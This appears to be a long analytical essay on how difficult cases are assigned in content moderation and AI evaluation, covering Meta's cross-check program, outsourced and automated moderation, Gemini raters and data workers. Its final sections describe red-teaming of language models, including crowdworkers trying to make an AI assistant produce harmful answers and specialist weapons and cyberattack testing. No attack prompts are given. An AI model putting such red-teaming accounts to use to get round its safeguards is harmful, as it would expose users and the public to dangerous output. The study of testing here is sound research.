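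Meta defends the restriction by arguing that decisions become worse and less consistent when larger groups of reviewers make them. That is plausible, but it means that a post can get the right decision only if it reaches the right team, and very few do. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* in December 2022. The opinion reports that cross-check sent about 0.01% of the content flagged for enforcement to reviewers who could apply these rules and exceptions. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day at the time, which implies that roughly 10,000 posts a day reached those reviewers.

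### Extra reviews for prominent users

Cross-check, Meta's program for preventing mistaken removals, is the best-documented example of a company deciding whose cases get senior attention. When software or a moderator flags an ordinary user's post as a violation, Meta usually removes it or covers it with a warning. If the user is on a cross-check list, the post stays up while more people review it.

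The public learned how the program worked in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, though it fully answered only 58 of the 74 questions the Board put to it. At that time, a listed user's post could go through five reviews:

1. Software or a moderator flags the post.
2. A regional team of employees and contractors, who know the language and the local context, checks it.
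3. The Early Response Team, which has deeper policy expertise, decides whether to act. No one before this stage can remove the post.
4. In difficult cases, that team consults policy experts and the local legal, communications and public policy staff.
5. Occasionally, Meta's global leadership decides.

Each stage is more senior than the last, but not necessarily more accurate. The Early Response Team had no language or regional expertise and relied on translations and background from the regional team. The process also ends as soon as any reviewer finds no violation, so each added review makes it more likely that a violating post stays up. If each reviewer after the first flag were independently wrong 10% of the time, two reviews would lead Meta to remove only 1% of harmless posts but leave up 19% of violating ones. With four reviews, Meta would remove almost no harmless posts but leave up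 34% of violating ones.

Meta accepted this imbalance, telling the Oversight Board that it generally considered preventing mistaken removals more important than limiting views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship". The lists included governments, news organizations, businesses, advertisers and people whom Meta had often penalized by mistake. When deciding whom to add, Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake.

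With the extra reviews, decisions about listed users took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta said the longest waits were for less severe violations, but the Oversight Board cites press reports that the soccer star Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

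Ordinary users had weaker protection. From 2021, software could select any flagged post for another review, based on factors such as its likely reach, the sensitivity of the topic and the chance that the flag was a mistake. But the regional teams had to review listed users' posts first. If no one reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Most of the selected posts never reached the Early Response Team, so nobody considered whether an exception applied.

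When reviewers reached these posts, they overturned the original decision in about 80% of cases in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was probably penalizing a significant number of harmless posts only because reviewers never reached them. The error rate among unreviewed posts may have been lower, since the software prioritized the most likely mistakes, but it would have to be far lower for the problem to be small. In a decision on an individual case, the Oversight Board described a separate Meta channel for finding likely mistakes after the company has acted on a post. Meta can restore a post through this channel, but by then the post may have lost most of its audience.

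Reviewers overturned between 30% and 90% of decisions about listed users, depending on the period. Meta used this rate to justify its cross-check program, but the rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a later reviewer may be wrong or more lenient toward a powerful user. Meta gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so the program's central assumption, that more senior review leads to better decisions, remains untested.

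### Cross-check since 2022

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, said it would assess one, and declined five. It promised to eliminate the backlog for listed users and to find reviewers who spoke the relevant language wherever possible. It said it already removed some extremely severe content while a review was pending. It agreed only to explore sending ordinary users' selected posts more often to reviewers who could apply every rule. It refused to publish how many views violating posts received while awaiting review, which would have been the most direct measure of the harm.

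Meta renamed the list-based part of the program Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. The list grew from 13,500 American accounts in 2020 to 799,000 by 2025, according to *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he had not seen the list and was not sure whether the company had adopted the Board's 2022 recommendations. In testimony to a New Mexico jury, he disputed that the list contradicted Meta's public statements about removing violating content without exception, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*.

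A longer list of accounts might be fairer, because more people would get a second review before Meta removes their posts. It could also lengthen delays, since the program already had more work than its reviewers could handle in 2022. The number of accounts doesn't reliably indicate how many posts senior staff review, and that second number is needed to tell whether specialists now see more of the hard cases.

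### Risk to the company and risk to others

Meta's cross-check program is evidence against a simple version of the avoidance hypothesis. Meta sends the cases that could embarrass it to its most senior people, who cannot leave them for contractors. According to the Oversight Board, the program had explicitly ranked tiers before 2021, with contract reviewers handling the lowest and the Early Response Team joining in only on the highest.

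But a case that is risky for the company may not have high stakes for anyone else. A celebrity whose post is removed can call an executive, but an unknown activist whose footage of police violence is removed usually cannot, even if the footage matters far more to the public. Meta's specialists aren't necessarily avoiding the activist's case, since it may never have reached them.

Cross-check also deals only with posts that somebody has already flagged as violations. If a moderator judges a real threat from an obscure user harmless, the program does nothing. An AI company that copied it would have the same gap as OpenAI's appeals process, which can correct only mistaken bans.

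### Checking a random sample of closed cases

The most direct remedy is for specialists to re-review a random sample of the cases that front-line reviewers have closed. This doesn't depend on the front line recognizing a hard case, or on a user being important enough to complain. If a share p of closed cases is wrong, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

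If 5% of closed cases were decided wrongly, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So if specialists check 59 cases and correctly find no mistakes, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, the company would need a larger sample of around 460 cases.

A small sample is much less likely to include the mistakes that matter most. In the 1,000-case example, front-line reviewers settle about 959 cases. If they err on 4% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, they make about 41 mistakes, but only about 3 are on hard cases. A sample of 59 would have only an 18% chance of including a mistake on a hard case. For a 95% chance, specialists would have to check about 900 cases from a stream with the same mix.

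The company can reduce the number of checks it needs by sampling more heavily where hard cases are likely, such as among conversations that a classifier scored as ambiguous or that a reviewer closed unusually fast. If it could identify a tenth of the closed cases that contained half of the hard ones, about 180 checks within that group would give a 95% chance of finding a mistake on a hard case. It should still sample some of the remaining cases to learn which hard cases its method misses.

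The specialists should not see the original decision, because it might anchor their own. They will also miss some mistakes. If they recognize only 85% of them, the company needs 69 cases instead of 59. When the chat log lacks the necessary information, a specialist who disagrees with the front line may not have found a mistake, so it helps to have a second specialist judge those cases separately.

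Another safeguard is to have several people judge the same case before closing it. Meta's Dynamic Multi Review system requires more reviews for posts that are spreading quickly or could do serious harm. If two front-line reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of escalating a hard case, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them escalated it, so about 17 of the 20 hard cases would reach specialists. The two reviewers would also send up about 58 easy cases instead of 29. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

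Meta already samples content regularly for another purpose, to measure how much violating material remains on its services. Ofcom notes that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snap have published metrics based on how often people view such material. These metrics suit services where the concern is widely seen posts. A private conversation with a chatbot has one viewer, so a company reviewing such conversations should instead weight mistakes by the harm they could cause.

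## Who moderates the hardest content as platforms automate

Hard cases can also end up with low-paid reviewers because the work is contracted out. A social media company hires an outside firm whose staff judge whatever arrives, so nobody senior gets to choose whether to take those cases. Software is now replacing many of these reviewers, which changes both the number and the kinds of cases people see.

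### Outsourced moderators

In a New York University report, *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) counted about 15,000 people moderating Facebook and Instagram. The great majority worked for outside vendors, in countries including the Philippines, India and Kenya. Users and software reported more than three million Facebook items a day, or about 200 for each moderator. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong, which Barrett calculated would mean about 300,000 mistakes a day.

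Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that companies give this vital work to "your most precarious employees, who technically aren't even your employees". She thinks this gives the companies "plausible deniability". If so, they are doing what the first players did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, handing a decision to someone else to escape blame. But Barrett also notes that outsourcing saved the companies a lot of money and let them hire quickly without worrying about later layoffs, which would be reason enough to outsource even if nobody cared about blame.

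In Kenya, the outside firm Sama did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a former Sama moderator, an Ethiopian she calls Wabe, for *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. He earned less than $2 an hour and judged hundreds of photos and videos in an eight-hour shift, with 60 to 70 seconds for each. Many of his colleagues were migrants or refugees who could not afford to turn down work. More than 180 moderators, including Wabe, sued Meta for $1.6 billion over their pay, their working conditions and what they considered unfair dismissal.

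This fits the avoidance hypothesis's second claim, that risky cases go to people at the bottom of the pipeline, but it isn't evidence for the first, that skilled people shun them. It also shows why low pay is a poor measure of skill. Wabe lacked time and authority, but he had taught science at a university and knew Ethiopia well, so he may have judged Ethiopian posts more accurately than a senior employee in California would have.

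### Distressing content and difficult content

In January 2022, software flagged a livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia's civil war and sent it to Wabe. He recognized some of the victims as friends he had grown up with. When he asked for a five-minute break, his supervisor refused.

The video was extremely distressing but probably easy to classify. Counseling, breaks and limits on exposure would help reviewers in Wabe's position, while sending such videos to more senior people would mostly shift the suffering to them.

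Some distressing content is also difficult to judge. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing an explosion in the Vietnam War, because it broke the rules on nudity and child exploitation. After a public outcry, the company restored the picture and created an exception for newsworthy content. It was clear what the photograph showed, but deciding whether the rule should apply was difficult, and Meta now reserves that decision for its specialized teams. A massacre video can raise the same problem if it is evidence of a war crime.

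Hate speech and harassment are often hard to judge even when they aren't gruesome. Barrett reported that in 2020 software could remove some spam and nudity, but hate speech and harassment usually still needed a person who understood the context. He also found that moderators lost time and attention to disputes with the people who checked their work, which probably made their judgments worse.

### Posts that reviewers cannot read

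A Latvian speaker can easily judge a threat written in Latvian, which is nearly impossible for anyone else. Language therefore makes cases hard mainly when the pipeline sends them to reviewers who can't read them. More training or seniority would not help those reviewers much, but sending the post to someone who reads the language might solve the problem immediately.

Failing to do so can have severe consequences. Barrett found that Facebook had expanded into countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia without enough moderators who understood local languages and cultures, and people used the platform to stoke ethnic and religious violence. Moderators may also need to know the dialect. A 2022 assessment for Meta by the consultancy BSR raised the problem of Arabic posts reaching reviewers who did not know the dialect, a mismatch that is hidden when a system labels every such post "Arabic".

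According to the European Commission, European Union law now requires very large platforms to report at least every six months on their moderation teams, including their qualifications and languages. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of that year. The table compares a few languages, using Facebook's monthly users in the country where each language is mainly spoken. It also gives the overturn rate, the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed.

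| Language | Reviewers | Users per reviewer | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 41,000 | 6.8% |
| German | 635 | 52,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Latvian | 3 | 367,000 | 10.2% |

A Latvian post clearly has less chance of reaching a qualified reader than a Croatian one, though the ratios are rough because the reviewers also cover Instagram and people do not always post in their country's main language. Three reviewers can't cover a single desk around the clock, which takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish. If that Maltese reviewer makes a mistake, an appeal must go back to the same person or to someone who may not read Maltese.

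The overturn rates don't show that understaffed languages get worse decisions. Maltese had the highest rate, 24.7%, but Italian, with hundreds of reviewers, came second, and Irish, with no reviewers, had one of the lowest, 6.3%. A low rate may mean that the software made few mistakes, that few users complained, or that nobody could recognize the mistakes.

Meta also had about 4,600 "language agnostic" reviewers around the world, who handle content that generally contains no words, such as nudity. This is sensible as long as the software sends them only such content. TikTok moved in the same direction earlier. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that the company had reduced its English, French and German moderators and added more who were not assigned to a language. The company had no moderators for Maltese or Irish.

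The information on qualifications is much vaguer. Meta says it has reviewers who are experts in areas such as child safety and counterterrorism, and that those who review allegedly illegal content get several weeks of training. It does not say how many experts it has for each area or language, so outsiders cannot tell whether any reviewer who reads Latvian also knows how terrorist groups recruit.

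### The cases that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the parts of a job that designers do not know how to automate. If that holds for content moderation, a company that automates it will leave human moderators with fewer cases, but those cases will be harder on average.

Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 fit this pattern:

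| Type of violation | Total removals | Removed by software | Share of all other removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 1% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 4% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 26% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 11% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 14% |

Software made 81% of the removals. Bullying, hateful conduct, and violence and incitement together accounted for only an eighth of all removals, but half of those that software did not make. These counts leave out posts that a person reviewed and allowed. A low rate of automation is also an imperfect sign of difficulty, because software may be unable to identify a remark as bullying until the victim reports it, when the case may be obvious.

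Automation can leave reviewers short of time even when it greatly reduces their queue. In the earlier stream of 1,000 cases, 20 are hard. If an easy case takes one minute and a hard one takes ten, people need 1,180 minutes to review them all. If software decides 900 of the easy cases, the share of hard cases in the human queue rises from 2% to 20%, and the remaining work takes 280 minutes. The number of cases falls by 90%, but the work falls by only 76%. If a company also cut its reviewers by 90%, the remaining reviewers would have 118 minutes to do 280 minutes of work.

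The example assumes the software defers on all 20 hard cases. If it confidently decides eight of them wrongly, no person reviews those eight. The human queue then looks easier than it should, as the specialists' queue did when front-line reviewers failed to escalate.

### Meta's plan to automate most reviews

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators. Meta said experts would still make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta's longer account of the change, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), adds that the company planned to strengthen its specialized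 team.

People review some of these cases because the consequences are serious, whether or not software could decide them. An appeal against a disabled account, for example, may be easy to decide if the user was plainly running a scam. Meta also wants AI to take on drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Some of those cases are surely hard, so the cases left to people at Meta will not simply be the hardest ones.

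According to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), which summarizes a June report in the Financial Times, large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta intended AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) is misleading because the figure refers to reviews, not to staff. Hutchinson also leaves out that the plan covers only some types of content.

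The plan is compatible with Meta's promise about experts. If AI handles nine in ten reviews, experts could handle the rest, and hard cases might get more skilled attention than they did from vendors. But this requires the AI to send the hard cases to experts, and Meta to keep enough experts to review them properly.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarizes accounts that Meta insiders gave The Guardian in November. They described "skeleton teams", some of them half their former size. One insider had repeatedly tried to contact colleagues about a problem, then learned that Meta had disbanded their teams. Another said it had become much harder to reach someone who could help, especially with "a highly nuanced case". The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* mentions an insider who had earlier told the Financial Times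 that there was too little oversight for such a quick change.

These are a few unnamed employees at a company that has been cutting jobs, so they may not be representative, and Meta rejects the criticism. Its own figures do show fewer moderators. Social Media Today reports that the number covering the EU fell 23%, from about 7,700 in Meta's March 2026 disclosure to about 5,900 in the next one. The totals don't show how many of those who left were vendors' staff doing routine work and how many were specialists. If nearly all were vendors' staff, the remaining cases would be more likely to reach an expert, which is the opposite of what the avoidance hypothesis predicts.

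RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February, leaving more than 1,000 low-paid Kenyan annotators out of work.

### Better averages and worse decisions

Meta defends the change by saying that, in its tests, the new systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against violating content and find 10% more actual violations. These are real improvements, but an average mostly reflects easy cases because there are so many of them.

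The novice in the earlier 100-case example errs on 4% of 90 routine cases and 40% of 10 hard ones, making 7.6 mistakes on average. A system that made 13% fewer would make 6.6. The following two systems would both achieve this:

| | Errors on routine cases | Errors on hard cases | Total mistakes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4% | 40% | 7.6 | 83.6 |
| System A | 1% | 57% | 6.6 | 114.9 |
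| System B | 4% | 30% | 6.6 | 63.6 |

As before, a mistake on a hard case causes 20 times the loss. System A would increase the harm by more than a third, while System B would reduce it by almost a quarter. Readers can't tell from Meta's average which system its AI resembles. For that, Meta would have to publish separate results for hard cases, preferably for each language.

Meta would also have to explain how it decides what counts as a mistake. It says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a reasonable standard for most posts, but on the hardest ones experienced reviewers may disagree or make the same mistakes. Heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals. Appeals are a good source of contested cases, but if most come from users whose posts Meta removed, the models will have been trained on few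 dangerous posts that a reviewer wrongly allowed.

Contested decisions seem to go wrong far more often than average. Meta reversed 4.1% of the automated actions it took on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, while the European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and the second figure covers many companies and includes human decisions. Still, the figures show that a low overall reversal rate can coexist with a high one among disputed decisions.

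Independent reviewers disagree with the platforms even more often. Outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts complaints about potentially violating content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But the dispute bodies saw only about 1,800 cases in those six months, so they can correct very few of the platforms' mistakes.

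### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has also cut the number of its human moderators. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of them in London. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. The 2026 figure was 64 higher than in the second half of 2025, so the decline had already happened by then.

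TikTok replies that software already does almost all of this work, accounting for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026 (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

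TikTok and Ouazar can both be right. In TikTok's percentage, a spam video counts the same as one that encourages suicide. The other 3% could be more than five million videos in three months, and the percentage excludes harmful videos that nobody removed. Ouazar's examples have high stakes and are often distressing, but many would be easy to recognize once a person saw them. Cutting moderators risks leaving no one to look at those cases, and leaving subtle ones to people with too little time or knowledge to judge them.

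### The benefits of automation

Moderators have good reason to want software to take over some of their work. Meta says AI is better suited to "repetitive reviews of graphic content", and a system that recognizes another copy of a massacre video spares someone from watching it. If such videos are easy to classify, the company loses little accuracy by automating their review. But moderators may not end up better off, because they may lose their jobs.

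AI could also help with languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures are not directly comparable, because 80 widely spoken languages might already cover most internet users. Still, a model can read Latvian posts when all three human reviewers are off duty, and even a mediocre model may do better than a reviewer who cannot read the language.

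But a system that covers a language may still judge content in it poorly. The employees who spoke to The Guardian said the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. A model could be better than having no suitable reviewer in Maltese and still be worse than the experienced German reviewers it replaces. Meta could use models first where human coverage is weakest and keep human reviewers longer where they are good.

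Software may be better than people at some hard cases. In one of Meta's tests, AI prevented an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each looked harmless to a human reviewer, but together they suggested a hacker. Another system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Bainbridge's argument still applies to whatever the software cannot do, but as the software improves, the cases left for people may not be the ones they used to find hardest.

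### Measuring whether human queues are getting harder

The platforms' published figures are not enough to determine whether reviewers' work has become harder or their decisions less accurate. The EU disclosures give headcounts and removals, and the overturn rate Meta offers as an indicator of accuracy covers only automated decisions.

The mix of violations has changed. According to Social Media Today, reports of terrorism-related content on Instagram were almost 38% higher in Meta's August 2026 disclosure than in the second half of 2025, while bullying and harassment on Facebook fell by about 30%. New rules, different user behavior or better detection could explain these changes. They also concern the type of content, which is only loosely related to how difficult a case is.

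Comparing prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, does not work well either, because Meta's estimates depend on reviewers' labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that changes in reviewers' training and workflows had affected the measurement. A rise in measured prevalence may therefore mean only that reviewers have become better at spotting violations.

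A better test would hide the same old cases in reviewers' queues before and after each stage of automation. If reviewers made more errors on those cases, they would have become less accurate, perhaps from fatigue, lost experience or the departure of skilled colleagues. If their accuracy on the old cases held steady while errors on new cases rose, the queue would probably have become harder. The company would need to replace cases that reviewers remembered and allow for changes in its rules. Meta already audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers, so it could probably run this test at little extra cost.

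## Who rates, red-teams and reviews difficult AI outputs

At AI companies, who gets the difficult work depends on the job. Raters mostly take the tasks a vendor gives them, while red-teamers have often picked their own topics. Reviewers look at flagged conversations first, but senior managers can make the final decision.

### Gemini raters who can no longer skip

Many of the people who rate answers from Gemini, Google's main AI model, work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic used to tell raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Android Authority. In December 2024, it passed on a new rule from Google that raters should no longer skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge. Instead, they should rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field.

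Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question that reaches a rater with no scientific background. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers* reports that raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content. One contractor objected that skipping had improved accuracy by leaving prompts to people with more expertise. Google told Engadget that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

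That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because ratings can shape a product without being used to train it. For example, managers might use them to decide which version of a model to release.

An invented example shows the drawbacks and benefits of the old rule. Suppose 1 rater in 20 is qualified to judge a cardiology question. Qualified raters get 15% of such questions wrong and the others get 40% wrong, the same error rates as the expert and the novice in the 100-case example.

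| Rule | Average number of people who see each question | Wrong ratings per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified raters skip | 20 | 15 |
| Nobody skips | 1 | 39 |
| Nobody skips, but a specialist redoes any rating marked as outside the rater's field | 2 | 15 |

Letting raters skip is accurate but slow, which would be one reason to end it. The method in the last row is nearly as fast as having nobody skip, and Google already asks raters for the notes it would need. It isn't publicly known whether specialists ever see those questions.

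Google could also combine ratings from many unqualified people, but extra votes add little when raters make the same mistakes, and people who know no cardiology will probably favor the same confident, well-written answer. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 27 of them would be about as accurate as one qualified rater.

The Gemini rule is a clear example of assignment. The unqualified raters wanted to pass these questions on, but the company stopped them. There is no sign that cardiologists turned the questions down.

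### Google's better-qualified raters

Google's contractors had raised similar complaints in 2023, while working on Bard, Gemini's predecessor. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg report in which six of them said they assessed answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws, without having specific expertise. Some of their deadlines were as short as three minutes.

In the same year, Google began building a team of "super raters". Goreja (2025) describes them as people with advanced degrees in particular fields, including teachers and writers. Fraizer (2025) profiled one of the first 25, Ricardo Levario, whose nearly ten years of work in elementary schools would help him judge a lesson plan but not an answer about cardiology.

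In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. Most of them worked at GlobalLogic, and the cuts reached the super rater program, which Tom's Hardware says required a master's degree or a doctorate. One possible reason is that Google was reportedly developing an AI model to rate answers, but many of the workers believed they were cut for complaining about pay. Either way, Google lost some of its more qualified raters for reasons unrelated to avoiding hard questions. Google does not appear to have said whether the rule against skipping still applies.

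### Training, time and unpaid waiting

Poor training and short deadlines seem to be common among American data workers, the people who label data, rate answers and test models. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 of them between April and July 2025, and longer interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median worker had been with their employer for a year.

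The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organizes workers at Google's parent company, produced the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the Communications Workers of America. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. Dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to answer, so 87% is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry. The survey asked workers what they thought of their training and did not measure the accuracy of their ratings.

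It also reports that about two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A rater who skips an unfamiliar question may therefore earn nothing until the next one arrives. This gives raters a reason to judge things they don't understand, even when a company allows skipping.

### Expert marketplaces

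Vendors increasingly offer AI companies specialists as well as general raters. In October 2026 the data company iMerit launched a platform called iMerit Scholars. The announcement, IT Business Net's *iMerit, an EXL Company, launches iMerit Scholars platform* (2026), describes an AI "talent war" that is shifting to "domain expertise". iMerit has an interest in saying so because it sells experts, but it probably would not have built the platform if it expected no customers.

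SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, examined 30 firms that supply data work to large technology companies. It linked Google and Microsoft to 15 of these firms each. Some suppliers, such as Telus Digital, employ or contract workers directly. Others, including Mercor and Scale AI, have a large pool of online workers who take jobs by the task or project.

General rating work continues alongside this, as in OpenAI's Project Lily. Freelance raters are not necessarily well-paid specialists. In the union's survey, independent contractors earned a median of about $21 an hour, roughly the same as vendors' full-time employees.

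If AI companies pay experts to judge questions that general raters cannot, the hardest questions go to more skilled people, which counts against the avoidance hypothesis. But an expert who chooses between projects can also turn down a contentious one, and someone less qualified may then take it. The marketplaces know whom they invited to each project, what it paid and who accepted, so they could check whether this happens by comparing who accepts contentious projects with who accepts ordinary ones in the same field at the same pay. None of them appears to have published such a comparison.

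### Red-teamers who choose their own topics

Early red-teaming gave participants a lot of choice. The best-documented example is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The AI company Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, almost all through Mechanical Turk, to try to make an AI assistant behave badly. They made 38,961 attempts.

The instructions warned participants about upsetting material and encouraged them to choose topics within their own risk tolerance. Participants saw a short list of examples, but no topic was required. The researchers also suggested taking breaks and switching to other kinds of work.

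About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, or more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some participants were much better than others at getting harmful answers. Others made many near-identical attempts with little thought, probably because Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations.

The topics were also unevenly represented. In a random sample of 1,000 attempts that reviewers labeled by subject, discrimination and hate speech were the most common, while child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common. People may have avoided the most disturbing subjects, as the instructions allowed, or may not have thought of them. Nobody in the study tried to misuse the model's ability to write computer code, though that topic is not distressing. Ganguli and colleagues thought experts might have tried it.

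The data would support the avoidance hypothesis only if the more effective red-teamers chose the safer topics. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each person's effectiveness but did not compare it with the topics that person chose. They released the dataset, so another researcher could probably make the comparison, though the topic labels cover only about 3% of the attempts.

Some attempts were also too technical for the people making them to judge. A crowdworker who asks for instructions to make a weapon may not know whether the answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their participants had the necessary expertise and suggested bringing in specialist organizations.

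### Judging whether an attack succeeded

Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded, so judging success was itself a hard task in the strict sense. Three people rated each of the 1,000 sampled conversations on a five-point scale. Their agreement with one another and with the person who made the attempt was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

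Ganguli and colleagues thought this review work might harm participants more than the attacks did, because reviewers had to read conversations they had not chosen to start. They therefore gave it only to workers from the freelance platform Upwork, with whom they had a closer relationship. These reviewers earned at least $20 an hour instead of a fee per task, and they could preview a conversation and skip it. The researchers could support these workers, who were not necessarily better than others at judging the conversations.

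### Specialists for the most dangerous tests

Red-teaming has changed considerably since 2022, and AI companies now commonly recruit biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and security researchers to test whether it could help with a cyberattack. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI has a network of outside experts from many fields, and that Meta and Google have their own security teams.

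This is specialist handling, and it counts against the avoidance hypothesis because people with relevant skills run the tests with the highest stakes. Companies can hire these specialists because they can name the dangers in advance. They can't recruit in the same way for a harm that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep using large and varied groups of testers.

Specialists who don't work with the company may have more reason to stay away, because it may suspend their accounts or take legal action if they test a model's safeguards. A ban would be particularly harmful to someone who uses the model in the rest of their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "safe harbors" against both risks, which would protect only testers who disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. A company could offer much of this protection immediately by publishing what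 it permits and promising not to retaliate against critics.

Such proposals suggest that the fear is real, but they don't show how many tests it has prevented. If independent experts stay away, the company's own staff and contractors may do the work instead, and may be equally skilled. The tests most likely to disappear are those the company would not have thought of or wanted.

The law also limits who can test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse imagery. Making or possessing such images is a crime in many countries, so a tester who gets a model to produce them may break the law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized AI developers and child-protection organizations run these tests. Without such an exception, an expert may refuse the work because it is illegal, and a less skilled person cannot legally do it instead.

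### When success is the upsetting part

In the earlier models of rejection and blame, skilled people have less to fear from a hard case because they are less likely to fail. In red-teaming, the most skilled testers may instead have the strongest reason to avoid disturbing topics, because success exposes them to harmful material. A tester who succeeds on 60% of attempts will see three times as much of this material as one who succeeds on 20%, and will have caused the model to produce it.

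In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team models, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). They found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language. Another preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts, partly because it was reassuring not to have written them.

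Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, so the finding describes some people's experience rather than a measured relationship. Zhang and colleagues also did not count how many skilled red-teamers had refused a topic or quit.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that typing to a machine might be so upsetting because red-teamers have to play someone with bad intentions and help create the material, whereas moderators mostly look at material that other people have made. Pendse and colleagues cite a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a character in virtual reality. The participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress, and they showed some stress even when they communicated with her only by text.

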